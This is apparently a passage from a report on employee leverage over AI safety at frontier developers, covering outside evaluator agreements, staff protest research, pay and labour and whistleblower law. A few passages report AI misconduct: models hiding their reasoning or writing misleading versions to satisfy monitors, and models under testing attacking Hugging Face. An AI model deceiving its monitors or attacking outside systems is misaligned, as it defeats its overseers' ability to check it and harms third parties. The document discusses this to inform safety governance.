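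Under the agreement, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers described by Reuters. SecureBio, which is checking the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish. Anthropic says it is also in early talks with Hugging Face.

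OpenAI's four assessors are Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far and look for bad behaviour that the company's own monitors missed. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement resembles contract work more than independent assessment. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September.

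| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Redactions | Narrow ones, which METR can question in public | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

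Under Apollo's terms, it can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also means that an employee who tells Apollo about a skipped test should say where the record is, because Apollo can't publish the claim on their word alone.

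Evaluators have access, which one company gave within about five weeks and the other within about nine. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes fairly close to what Amodei promised. OpenAI's agreements are narrower. The first phase had only just begun in late November, so nobody could yet judge what OpenAI would do with an awkward finding.

### Keeping a model in or not training it

By then some employees thought evaluators were not enough. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on internal debates that Axios had learned about from more than two dozen sources. Both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Researchers said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of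 it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

Some of the employees thought the problems were fixable, others wanted the companies to keep future models for internal use, and a third group wanted them to stop training new ones. Several said executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were, and some feared the executives would choose profits over safety.

Mills doesn't say how many employees hold each view, and the sources are anonymous. Alarmed employees are also more likely to call a reporter. The article is good evidence of a serious argument inside both companies, but not that most staff were on one side.

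Staff who want to bargain over this should consider carefully whether to ask a company to withhold a model from release or to stop training. Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it, but the company's own researchers would still use it every day, and the attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was still testing. Anthropic's spokesperson made the same point to Axios: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A company might agree fairly easily not to release a model if it could use the model to speed up its own research and sell the results. A demand to stop training would address more of the danger, but it would hurt the company so much that a few dozen employees could hardly win it.

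OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow down releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. In these replies, neither company gave a date or named an event that would make it stop.

Members of Congress responded quickly to the report. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to put off action until the following year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Anthropic had gone public by then, and in premarket trading that day its shares fell below their listing price for the first time. It is impossible to tell whether the report contributed to the fall, but employees who speak to reporters, many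 of whom own shares, can now see the share price the same morning.

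## What surveys, counts and pay data show about staff power

Anonymous sources can show that a company's staff are arguing about safety, but not how often such arguments change what the company does. Researchers have studied this by cataloguing protests by technology workers and by asking engineers what they did when they objected to their work. Most of this research covers the whole technology industry. The typical dispute is over a military contract or a surveillance product, and few cases involve staff demanding a safeguard.

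### Counting protests

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes campaigns by AI researchers between 2013 and 2019, covering autonomous weapons, ethics and safety, and organising inside technology companies. Some succeeded quickly. In April 2018, 50 people announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a suspected weapons project, and KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons. Belfield chose the cases to illustrate an argument and did not try to count wins and losses.

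Belfield considered five conditions that earlier research had linked to workers' bargaining power. Four favoured AI staff: their companies' products needed constant maintenance, replacements were hard to find, demand for AI skills exceeded supply, and staff seemed fairly willing to act together. The fifth, the structure of bargaining, favoured employers, because few staff belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. Belfield concluded that success so far had depended on a shared culture and scarce talent, and warned that both might change.

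The warning was sensible, and one of the favourable conditions already looks weaker. Belfield thought Google was easier to embarrass than Palantir because it relied on the public to use its products, but in 2026 Google's staff were fighting a sale to the Pentagon. An appendix also suggested that staff could have a veto over changes on military AI. Google and OpenAI have since signed Pentagon agreements although many employees objected, so perhaps staff never had a veto, or had one and didn't use it.

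Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, argued that a few famous cases can't explain why some campaigns succeed and others fail. They studied the 139 entries up to 2021 tagged "ethics" in Collective Action in Tech, an archive of about 500 protests by technology workers. Some entries described more than one action, which brought the total to 150 actions. They sorted these using the political scientist Gene Sharp's list of non-violent methods.

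Of the 150 actions, 73 were letters or petitions and only 11 were protest strikes. Technology workers have mostly chosen methods that require little of each participant, but the count doesn't measure whether strikes work better. The researchers described three campaigns in detail, all of which they considered successful.

They also borrowed a rule from the union organiser Jane McAlevey: "High concession costs require high power." A vocal minority could win a campaign for janitors because the employers could meet the demands cheaply, whereas nurses who want more hospital staff per patient may have to strike. This is the same comparison as the earlier one between p × L and C, but it comes from experience of union campaigns instead of algebra.

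*The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) uses the same archive, so its results are not independent of the larger count. It covers only the actions that concerned AI, 25 of more than 300 between 2010 and 2020. Ten of these were protests against particular contracts.

The paper also examined why workers thought they deserved a say. Some had been harmed by an AI system, like delivery drivers whose app told them to ride against traffic. Others objected to how something they had made was used, the usual argument in engineers' letters about military work. A third group claimed to know a system well enough to see how it would fail.

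Safety staff at a frontier developer would mostly rely on that last claim, which the chapter illustrates mainly with a 1986 letter to President Reagan. In it, a group that included fourteen AT&T employees wrote that the software for his "Star Wars" missile defence would have too many errors to run responsibly. None of the AI protests the chapter lists from before November 2019 asked for a safeguard against a model acting on its own.

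A count also gives every action the same weight. The letter against Project Maven, with its thousands of signatures, counts as one entry, and so does the refusal of nine influential Google engineers in 2018 to build an "air gap", a physical separation between machines holding government data and all others. Google needed the air gap to compete for sensitive military contracts. Boag and colleagues report that the refusal surprised the engineers' bosses and added to the pressure on Google, which did not want to alienate or bypass them. Because the nine were withholding work Google needed, managers may well have worried more about them than about a few hundred extra signatures.

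The bigger problem is that the archive favours protests that reporters notice, as Nedzhvetskaya and Tan acknowledge. They searched English-language news for words such as "petition" or "strike" close to words such as "employee", and only about 5 per cent of the entries came from public contributions. A private request that a manager grants on the spot will almost never appear. Seven large American companies account for 58 per cent of the actions.

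Suppose 100 teams ask for a safeguard and managers quietly grant 40 of the requests. Of the 60 refused teams, 20 go to the press, and five of those win. Anyone counting news stories would find a success rate of 25 per cent, when the true rate was 45 per cent. News counts could also overstate success, if organisers publicise their victories but not their failed petitions. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so these studies are a good guide to what staff have tried but not to how likely they are to succeed.

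### What engineers do when they object

Surveys and interviews with engineers capture some disputes that newspapers never report. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software engineers in the summer of 2022 and interviewed 21 of them. They recruited people through Twitter, programming forums and a developer meetup by asking about ethical concerns, so engineers who had such concerns were more likely to answer. The study therefore can't show how common these concerns are, and few participants would have had the bargaining power of a frontier AI researcher.

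Seventeen respondents described concerns about military uses, 14 about privacy, 13 about advertising and 11 about surveillance. The outcome depended heavily on how much of the business the concern called into question. An engineer who found an error in a safety simulation for construction cranes got an immediate investigation, because recent accidents had made everyone nervous. Another engineer, who worked for a payday lender and objected to payday lending, saw no point in raising the concern because the founders would have had to close the company. In the earlier model's terms, C was close to zero for the crane error and equal to the value of the whole firm for the payday lender.

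Several engineers got further by talking about money or resources than about ethics. A machine-learning researcher worried about software that identifies faces told managers the team was too short-staffed to build it. The project switched to the easier task of checking whether two pictures show the same person. Others deliberately did poor work, asked for a different project or gave an ultimatum. One told a manager to write him up or fire him because he would not work on a rushed hospital software update that might endanger patients, and management reconsidered.

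Resigning or refusing work had mixed results. One person believed their departure had probably doomed a project because nobody else on it could develop software well. A contractor heard that the client had cancelled the work after he left. Someone else turned down a contract, saw the company hire another person, and wished he had taken the job and done it badly. These are the engineers' own accounts, and they may overstate how hard they were to replace, but the pattern fits the model.

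Participants described financial limits most plainly, citing dependants, medical conditions and high prices. Those who had found it easier to act often had savings or no children, and one had received life insurance money after a parent's death. Immigration status could matter even more. One interviewee explained that Indian engineers on the US H-1B visa who lose a job have very little time to find another before they must leave the country, so they take whatever is available. Many frontier researchers are far richer than the engineers in this study, but wealth would not give those on visas more time to find a new job.

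Hostile managers deterred people from complaining, but so did friendly ones, because people didn't want to upset them. One interviewee found it easier to object when working remotely, since he cared less about his manager's opinion. Another was afraid of getting a bad reference.

Hardly any of the 21 interviewees mentioned acting as a group. One said managers might pause a project if they thought they would lose "a big chunk of employees", but only one brought up unions, and that person had tried to organise alone. We would expect this from Granovetter's thresholds, since most of these engineers never found out whether a colleague was waiting for them to speak.

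### Do staff want more safety than their managers?

Staff power makes AI safer only if staff use it for that purpose. Some people who have talked to employees of the major developers got the impression that the average employee worried less about safety than the executives did. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI's staff used their greatest show of strength to reverse an act of oversight, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic said in September 2026 that concern about safety rises with seniority.

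Another reason for doubt is that oil workers' and police unions defend their members' interests, which can differ sharply from the public's. An AI staff union might reasonably demand higher pay and faster growth.

The usual reply is that managers collect the gains from a risky product, while workers share the dangers with everybody else and may also lose their jobs if automation succeeds. This describes a contractor who labels data for an hourly wage much better than a researcher whose wealth is mostly company shares, and who therefore gains from a profitable release in the same way as the chief executive.

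Surveys of developers are not very reassuring either. *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) surveyed software developers in Silicon Valley and found that most recognised their products' influence on civil liberties and political debate, but often faced ethical dilemmas and pressure from above. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) appears to describe the same survey. Over half of the 421 developers questioned in 2024 had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Yet 74 per cent said they would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties", such as a security tool for watching citizens.

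The 74 per cent figure comes from a hypothetical question, and some respondents may have been thinking of restrictions they considered justified. It still suggests that few staff will refuse out of discomfort alone. Andrew Duca, who founded a tax software company, told IT Brew that as a developer earning seven figures, you will "turn your head to a lot of things". He also thought fear of not finding another job had grown.

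Some older evidence suggests that people in AI are more willing to leave their jobs than other technology workers. Belfield cites a British survey from 2019 in which 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers. The survey was too small for the exact ratio to be reliable. It also covered more than AI safety concerns, so someone who left a company over advertising in 2018, for example, was not necessarily worried about losing control of AI.

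None of these surveys sampled the staff of frontier developers. The closest substitute is the list of names on *Pacing the Frontier*, but people chose to sign it, often alongside their own executives, and it doesn't show what non-signers think. A proper survey would anonymously ask a random sample of capabilities and safety staff which safeguards they want and what they would give up for them. Asking their managers the same questions would also be useful.

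Even staff who cared deeply about AI's consequences might not want what the public wants. Selling and Strimling (2026), in *Shaping AI from within*, combined earlier studies with new data and found that AI developers' values and political outlook differ significantly from the general public's. This is a reason to be cautious when staff claim to speak for everyone. It doesn't make their safety demands wrong, since they may understand a technical risk that most people have never heard of.

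### The coal mine comparison

Better evidence on safety comes from coal mining, where unions have existed for much longer and accidents are easier to count. *Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz 2013) compared unionised and non-unionised underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010, controlling statistically for other differences between them. Earlier research on the 1970s and 1980s had found no evidence that unions made mines safer.

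Morantz found that unionised mines had roughly 15 to 30 per cent fewer traumatic injuries and roughly 30 to 80 per cent fewer deaths. The gap was widest among larger mines. The range for deaths is very wide partly because deaths are rare. Morantz could not assign unions to mines at random, so unmeasured differences between unionised and non-unionised mines may explain part of the gap.

It also found more injuries in total at unionised mines. Morantz attributes this to unionised miners reporting minor injuries that others keep quiet about, while a death or a crushed hand is hard to conceal at any mine. If staff at an AI developer gained the power to report problems safely, recorded incidents might likewise rise just as the company became safer, and a hasty reader would conclude that the staff had made things worse.

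The comparison supports the general idea that organised workers can reduce serious accidents. But miners who demand better roof supports are mainly protecting their own lives from a danger they can see, while AI researchers who demand a monitor would mainly be protecting strangers from an event that may never occur.

Miners therefore have stronger reasons to join a safety campaign and to keep it going after the first success. AI staff would need to rely more on conscience, or tie safety to something that affects them directly, such as protection from dismissal for raising a concern. Applying the 15 to 30 per cent figure from coal mines to AI would be a mistake.

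### What pay says about leverage

AI companies pay some staff enormous sums, which suggests that those people are hard to replace. In 2018, according to a newspaper report quoted by Belfield, AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. By 2026, Lovely was writing of leading researchers who could command billion-dollar pay packages. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that stock awards at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee. A few huge awards raise that average, so the typical employee probably got much less.

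High pay shows that L is large, but it can also lower p by giving staff more to lose. How much they lose depends on where they go. In a hypothetical case, a researcher has $6 million of unvested shares, and a rival offers the same salary with $5 million of new shares. Moving would cost the researcher $1 million. A researcher who decides that no frontier developer is safe enough and joins a nonprofit instead would lose the full $6 million and most of their salary.

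A threat to join a rival is therefore much cheaper for staff to carry out than a threat to leave the industry. It makes most sense when the rival already has the safeguard they are asking for. If every developer has the same fault, as Jacob Coxon believed, sincere staff have to threaten to leave the industry.

The best-known figures on staff movement between companies come from the *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) by the venture capital firm SignalFire. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction. Someone who makes that move may later leave Anthropic too, as Coxon did, and the figures predate the disputes of 2026.

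If departures are spread evenly, a team of forty would lose about seven people a year at OpenAI's rate and about four at Anthropic's. Managers at both companies already know how to cope with losses of that size. One more resignation, even on principle, looks much like the others on a staffing chart. The team can frighten its managers if all forty leave in the same week, because ordinary turnover never removes a whole team at once.

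Companies are also competing on the terms of their equity grants. The Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had stopped making new employees wait six months for their first equity to vest. The change was presumably meant to attract recruits, but it also lets a new researcher who discovers a serious problem in the second month leave with some equity.

### Share sales and listings

Until a company goes public, its staff depend on it to arrange sales of their shares, as OpenAI's former employees did in 2024. Staff may own valuable shares and still be unable to pay for a house or a year without work.

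A planned stock market listing can at first strengthen a company's hold on its staff. Staff who have waited years to sell their shares don't want to damage the price just before they can. The banks that handle a listing also usually insist on a lock-up, a period of about six months in which employees can't sell. Once it ends, employees can sell their vested shares without anyone's permission, and if they resign they lose only the unvested ones.

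The company's risk moves in the opposite direction. A public dispute could hurt it most shortly before the listing, when investors are deciding what to pay. The invented figures below are for a team that wants the $30 million safeguard.

| When the team makes its threat | Loss if it leaves | Chance that it leaves | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month before the listing | $400 million | 5 per cent | $20 million |
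| Month after the lock-up ends | $200 million | 20 per cent | $40 million |

With these numbers, the staff win the safeguard only after the lock-up, even though their departure would do twice as much damage before the listing. A few people who care little about money could reverse the result by making the pre-listing threat more believable. Managers can respond by granting new shares, and will probably offer the most to the people they most fear losing.

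Newly rich employees may also leave. Someone with $8 million in the bank can afford to stand up to a manager who ignores test results, but can also afford to quit instead of spending a year arguing. Hirschman worried that people who can leave easily will do so rather than push for change. Anthropic listed its shares in the autumn of 2026, so if its staff have a typical lock-up, most will be able to sell by the spring of 2027. It should then be clearer whether wealth makes them more outspoken or more likely to leave.

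### When AI does more of the research

Staff have this leverage only if the company would struggle to do the work without the people who leave. As Lovely warned, that may change as AI takes over more of the research.

Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its AI model, Claude, had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work.

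Anthropic made these measurements itself and used its own models to rate who was leading. It was also preparing to sell shares, which gave it a reason to want to look productive. Even if the figures are accurate, they don't mean that Anthropic could manage without 80 per cent of its programmers. A researcher who used to write code all day may now spend the day deciding what Claude should write and finding its mistakes. If the project stops when that researcher leaves, the company depends on them as much as before.

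Outside evidence suggests that this kind of judgement is still hard to replace. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results. This is only two cases, and newer models may do better. At OpenAI, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026).

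For now, automation probably weakens junior staff's bargaining power more than senior staff's. Junior engineers whose main skill is turning other people's ideas into working code compete directly with AI agents. Senior researchers who know which results to distrust may even become more valuable, because a mistake now wastes the work of a hundred agents.

Losing all forty researchers who wanted the $30 million safeguard would cost the company $200 million, so they could win it if the company saw more than a 15 per cent chance that they would all leave. If AI takes over enough of their work to halve that loss, the required chance doubles to 30 per cent.

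| Loss if all forty leave | The company should concede if p is above |
|---|---|
| $200 million | 15 per cent |
| $100 million | 30 per cent |
| $50 million | 60 per cent |
| $30 million or less | No value of p is enough |

The researchers are as determined as before, but a threat that used to work now fails unless they make it twice as believable. The expected penalty for breaking a promise also halves unless staff double their chance of discovering the breach.

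AI might also make the safeguard cheaper. If its cost fell to $15 million, the required chance would return to 15 per cent. That is plausible for a monitor, which is mostly software, but not for a delay, which may cost more when research is moving faster. Staff could also gain by organising. The loss from the whole team leaving at once would halve from $400 million to $200 million, so a united team could still win at 15 per cent.

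Automation could also leave the company with fewer people who each matter more. Suppose it keeps ten of the forty to direct the agents, and losing all ten would still cost $200 million. Ten people can meet in one room, and they need fewer colleagues to go first. But the managers choose which ten to keep. They could also offer each of the ten almost $3 million to stay and still spend less than the safeguard would cost. The same budget would give forty people less than $750,000 each.

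## What labour and whistleblower law protects

A company that wants to keep its researchers can offer them more money, but it can also fire one to warn the others. US employers can usually dismiss people for any reason or none, unless a specific law forbids it. For staff who act together, the most important exception is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. Its protection is much clearer for staff who seek better pay or working conditions than for staff who seek safer AI models.

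### Concerted activity

The Act protects concerted activity, which means employees acting together over their working conditions, with or without a union. A company that fires people for it commits an unfair labour practice, and the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the Act, can order the company to reinstate them with back pay.

Employees do not need a union for the National Labor Relations Act to protect them. Washington Aluminum fired non-union workers who walked out of a machine shop it had failed to heat, and the Supreme Court held in 1962 that the Act protected them (reprinted in Open Casebook's *Self-Organization and Protected Concerted Activity*). The Act usually does not protect a lone complaint unless the employee is speaking for colleagues or trying to involve them. *Appeal Gives Trump NLRB Chance To Mull Group Action Lines* (Campbell, 2026) describes an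 appeal that could narrow protection further, in the case of a worker who complained to a co-worker about a colleague's pay. Researchers would therefore be wise to find a colleague to join them before going to a manager.

It is less clear whether a safety demand counts as "mutual aid or protection", the purpose the National Labor Relations Act requires. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978). A Texas paper company had stopped employees from handing out a union newsletter because two of its four parts dealt with politics. One part opposed writing a ban on compulsory union membership into the state constitution. The other criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage, although everyone at the plant already earned more than that. The Court ruled for the employees, holding that staff may support people who work for other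 employers, and may appeal to legislators, if they are trying to improve their lot as employees.

That last condition is the hard one for safety campaigns to meet. The Court accepted that some causes have too little to do with employees' interests to qualify, and left the Board to decide case by case. A monitor that stops a model from attacking other people's computers, for example, mainly protects those people and not the company's employees. In 2004 the Board decided that the Act didn't protect two nurses at the Waters of Orchard Park nursing home who had reported excessive heat to a state hotline. It reasoned that they had acted for the residents and not for themselves. An AI company's lawyers would probably cite that decision against employees who campaigned for such a monitor.

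Staff can improve their chances of legal protection by explaining how a risk affects their own jobs. *Sustainability Meets Solidarity* (Gaskins, 2026) argues that the Act can protect climate campaigns if employees present climate change as a workplace issue, though this is not settled law. The nearest equivalent in AI is automated research, which could eliminate researchers' jobs. A letter that objects to it on those grounds has a decent claim to protection, and a stronger one than a letter about human extinction, which would hurt staff no more than anybody else.

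Staff also need to mention the workplace when they criticise the company in public. In 1953 the Supreme Court let a broadcaster fire technicians whose leaflets attacked the quality of its programmes but didn't mention their contract dispute. Appeals to government are somewhat safer. The Ninth Circuit held in *Kaiser Engineers v. National Labor Relations Board* (1976) that an engineering firm had broken the law by questioning and threatening employees over protected activity, and *Eastex* cites the case in support of appeals to legislators. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* would still have to show that they wrote to protect their interests as employees.

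### Supervisors, managers and SpaceX

The Act leaves out supervisors, so a company may fire them for joining in. A supervisor is anyone with authority to use independent judgement to hire, fire, promote, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or to do any of several similar things. Job title doesn't determine this, so a "team lead" who only answers colleagues' technical questions is still an employee, while a researcher with two assistants may be a supervisor if they decide what the assistants do and have to answer for the results. People who are very hard to replace often run teams, so some of the staff with the most leverage lack this protection.

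Courts also exclude managerial employees, who make company policy. In 1980 the Supreme Court put the professors at Yeshiva University in this group, because they largely decided what the university taught and how it graded students. The same reasoning might exclude a safety team that won the power to block releases, and its members would then lose some of their protection against dismissal.

A whole company can fall outside the Act too. The Board dropped charges against SpaceX after concluding that it lacked jurisdiction, according to OnLabor's *February 10, 2026* (2026). The best-known complaint against SpaceX came from engineers it fired after they circulated an open letter criticising Elon Musk. SpaceX now owns xAI, so the Act may not cover xAI's staff either.

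### What a union adds, and what it can bargain over

Staff can gain union recognition by persuading their employer to grant it or by winning a vote run by the National Labor Relations Board. Workers at the Wikimedia Foundation won their vote by 158 to 14 in 2026 after the foundation refused voluntary recognition, according to Engadget's *The Internet Archive's workers are unionizing*.

The union then represents everyone in its group, including those who voted no. The employer must bargain with it in good faith and give it the information it needs for the talks. The employer also may not change pay or working conditions without bargaining first. The union can win an enforceable contract that, for example, allows dismissal only for a good reason. In return, staff usually give up the right to strike while the contract is in force.

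The contract may take years, and researchers who expect AI to take over much of their work within two years can't wait that long. Andrias says that employers can delay recognition with legal challenges, and that the penalties for firing organisers or bargaining in bad faith are negligible. Employees of the airport contractor Unifi Aviation in three cities voted for a union in 2025. They still had no contract in December 2026, partly because of a dispute over which labour law covers them, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Appointee Accused of Blocking Thousands of Airport Workers* (2026).

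Even then, the employer has to bargain only over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", which can leave out a decision that ends workers' jobs. In *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981), a cleaning company was losing money on its contract with a Brooklyn nursing home, where its 35 or so cleaners had just voted for a union. The company ended the contract, gave the cleaners three days' notice and refused the union's request for time to negotiate. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects of its decision, such as severance pay, but not over the decision itself.

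The Court reasoned that managers sometimes need speed, flexibility and secrecy, and that a duty to bargain would let a union delay a decision it could not realistically improve. It treated work rules and the order of layoffs as matters between employer and employee, but said product design affects employees only indirectly. A model's architecture and built-in safeguards look a lot like product design.

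A union may still raise such a subject, and a willing company can put the result in a binding contract. But the union can't refuse to settle everything else until the company agrees to its demand on that subject. The ruling didn't decide whether companies must bargain over automation, so a union might be able to force talks about a plan to replace researchers with AI agents.

The table applies these rules to five asks. It is an estimate, because the leading cases are about paper workers, nurses and cleaners.

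| Ask | Does the Act protect staff who demand it together? | Must the company bargain with a union over it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against retaliation | Likely | Probably |
| More people on the safety team | Likely if the complaint is about workload, uncertain if it is about the model | Over workload |
| Outside audits | Uncertain | Probably only over whether staff may talk to the auditors |
| Halting a training run | Probably not, unless the run threatens their own jobs | Only over effects on staff |
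| Refusing a customer | Probably not | Only over effects, such as moving objectors to other work |

If the Act doesn't protect a demand, the company may fire people for making it, but the demand isn't illegal. Staff can often make a demand more likely to be protected by rewording it. Instead of demanding that a run stop, they could demand that nobody be disciplined for declining to work on a run that has no monitor. The reworded demand is safer for staff, but it does less to reduce the danger because managers could still find other people to start the run.

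### Strikes

The Act also protects strikes, but how well it protects strikers' jobs depends on why they walked out. In the Mackay Radio case of 1938, the Supreme Court said that an employer may hire replacements during a strike and keep them when it ends, leaving the strikers to wait for vacancies. This rule applies to strikes over matters such as pay and hours. OnLabor explains that employers may never permanently replace people who strike over an unfair labour practice, whether with other workers or with technology. A strike over the illegal firing of an organiser would therefore be much safer than a strike over staffing.

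In September 2026, about 14,000 security officers authorised a strike over unfair labour practices, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). They guard the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, but work for contractors such as Securitas. The Mackay rule is a serious threat to guards but less of one to leading researchers, whom a company would struggle to replace during a strike.

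Walking out completely is legally safer than a milder protest. Staff who draw full pay but refuse one task or deliberately work slowly generally lose the Act's protection, even if their complaint is about working conditions. So the research group that refuses to start an unmonitored run but carries on with its other work would be in a weaker legal position than if it walked out. The "research strikes" discussed at DeepMind would have the same problem in the United States.

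A union also may not pressure one company in order to hurt another. If Anthropic's staff formed a union and went on strike to make Anthropic stop buying computing power from a supplier they considered reckless, that would probably be an illegal secondary boycott. In 1982 the Supreme Court applied this ban to dockworkers who refused to handle Soviet cargo after the invasion of Afghanistan, even though their motive was political and they wanted nothing for themselves. A union strike to make Google drop a military customer might be illegal for the same reason, and Google could then seek damages as well as dismiss the strikers.

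### Could staff of rival companies agree to slow down?

Some supporters of staff organising argue, with some justification, that employees of rival companies could agree on a slowdown with less antitrust risk than their employers would face. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models, they would be competitors restricting what they offer customers, and good intentions would be a poor defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a professional society's defence that its ban on competitive bidding by engineers protected public safety.

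Workers have an exemption from antitrust law that companies lack. The Clayton Act of 1914 declares that human labour is not an article of commerce. The Supreme Court later held that antitrust law generally doesn't apply to a union that acts in its members' own interest and doesn't combine with non-labour groups.

A slowdown agreement could fail both conditions. The exemption is meant for disputes about employment, and a pause in research is mostly about the product. Researchers could reply that they were defending their jobs from automation, or that they were protesting and stood to gain nothing commercially, but a court might not accept either argument.

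The danger is greater if executives are involved. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against an electricians' union for joining with manufacturers and contractors to shut competitors out of New York City. If the chief executives of two AI companies quietly encouraged their staff to make a deal that the executives couldn't make themselves, the staff agreement could become evidence against everyone involved. *Pacing the Frontier* was much safer, although executives signed it, because it petitioned the government, which competitors may lawfully do together.

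The claim is most convincing when staff at each company make the same demand of their own employer, for reasons related to their own work and without any executive's involvement, and least convincing when they demand a pause that both chief executives already wanted.

### Whistleblower protection

An employee can blow the whistle alone, and the complaint needn't concern working conditions. But ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that these laws were little help to the signatories of the 2024 Right to Warn letter, because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

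California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Such an incident could involve a biological weapon made with a model's help or a model that escapes its developer's control.

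SB 53 also protects those staff if they report a breach of the law itself. The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee who learns that the company skipped a test required by its framework has a breach to report. The company may still weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification.

SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most safety researchers should qualify, but a pretraining researcher such as Jacob Coxon probably wouldn't. An older California law protects any employee who reports a legal violation to the authorities or a manager. SB 53 covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or METR.

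The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people. It would protect current and former employees and contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They would be protected when reporting security flaws that might let someone steal AI technology, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public, as long as they reasonably believed they were right. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November.

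If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats won both chambers in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) finds it unclear what they will do about AI. A separate House proposal would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to one sponsor's office (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The final wording would determine whether SB 53's protections for staff survived.

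The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects workers, contractors, job applicants and former staff who report breaches of certain EU laws. Since August 2026 those laws have included the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks. An employer that punishes someone after a report has to prove that it acted for another reason. Staff may also go to the press if the authorities fail to respond in time or the danger is imminent. The directive protects researchers in Paris or Dublin, but not those in San Francisco or London.

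| Law | What staff may report | Who it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Specific, substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Employees who work on critical safety risks | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Security flaws, breaches of federal law, failure to deal with a specific danger | Current and former employees, contractors | Pending |
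| EU directive and AI Act | Breaches of the AI Act | Workers, contractors, applicants, former staff | In force |

Employees still have to show that their dismissal was connected to what they reported. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues note that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation.

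Labour cases involve a similar dispute over why the employee was punished. Under a test that the Board reaffirmed in September 2026, its lawyers must show that the employee took part in protected activity, that the employer knew, and that the activity helped to motivate the punishment, according to Duane Morris' *NLRB Affirms in Precedential Decision* (2026). The employer can still win by showing that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway. A company with strict secrecy rules can often find a real breach by someone who talks to outsiders, so this defence may succeed even if the person's complaints also annoyed management.

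### Visas, secrets and shares

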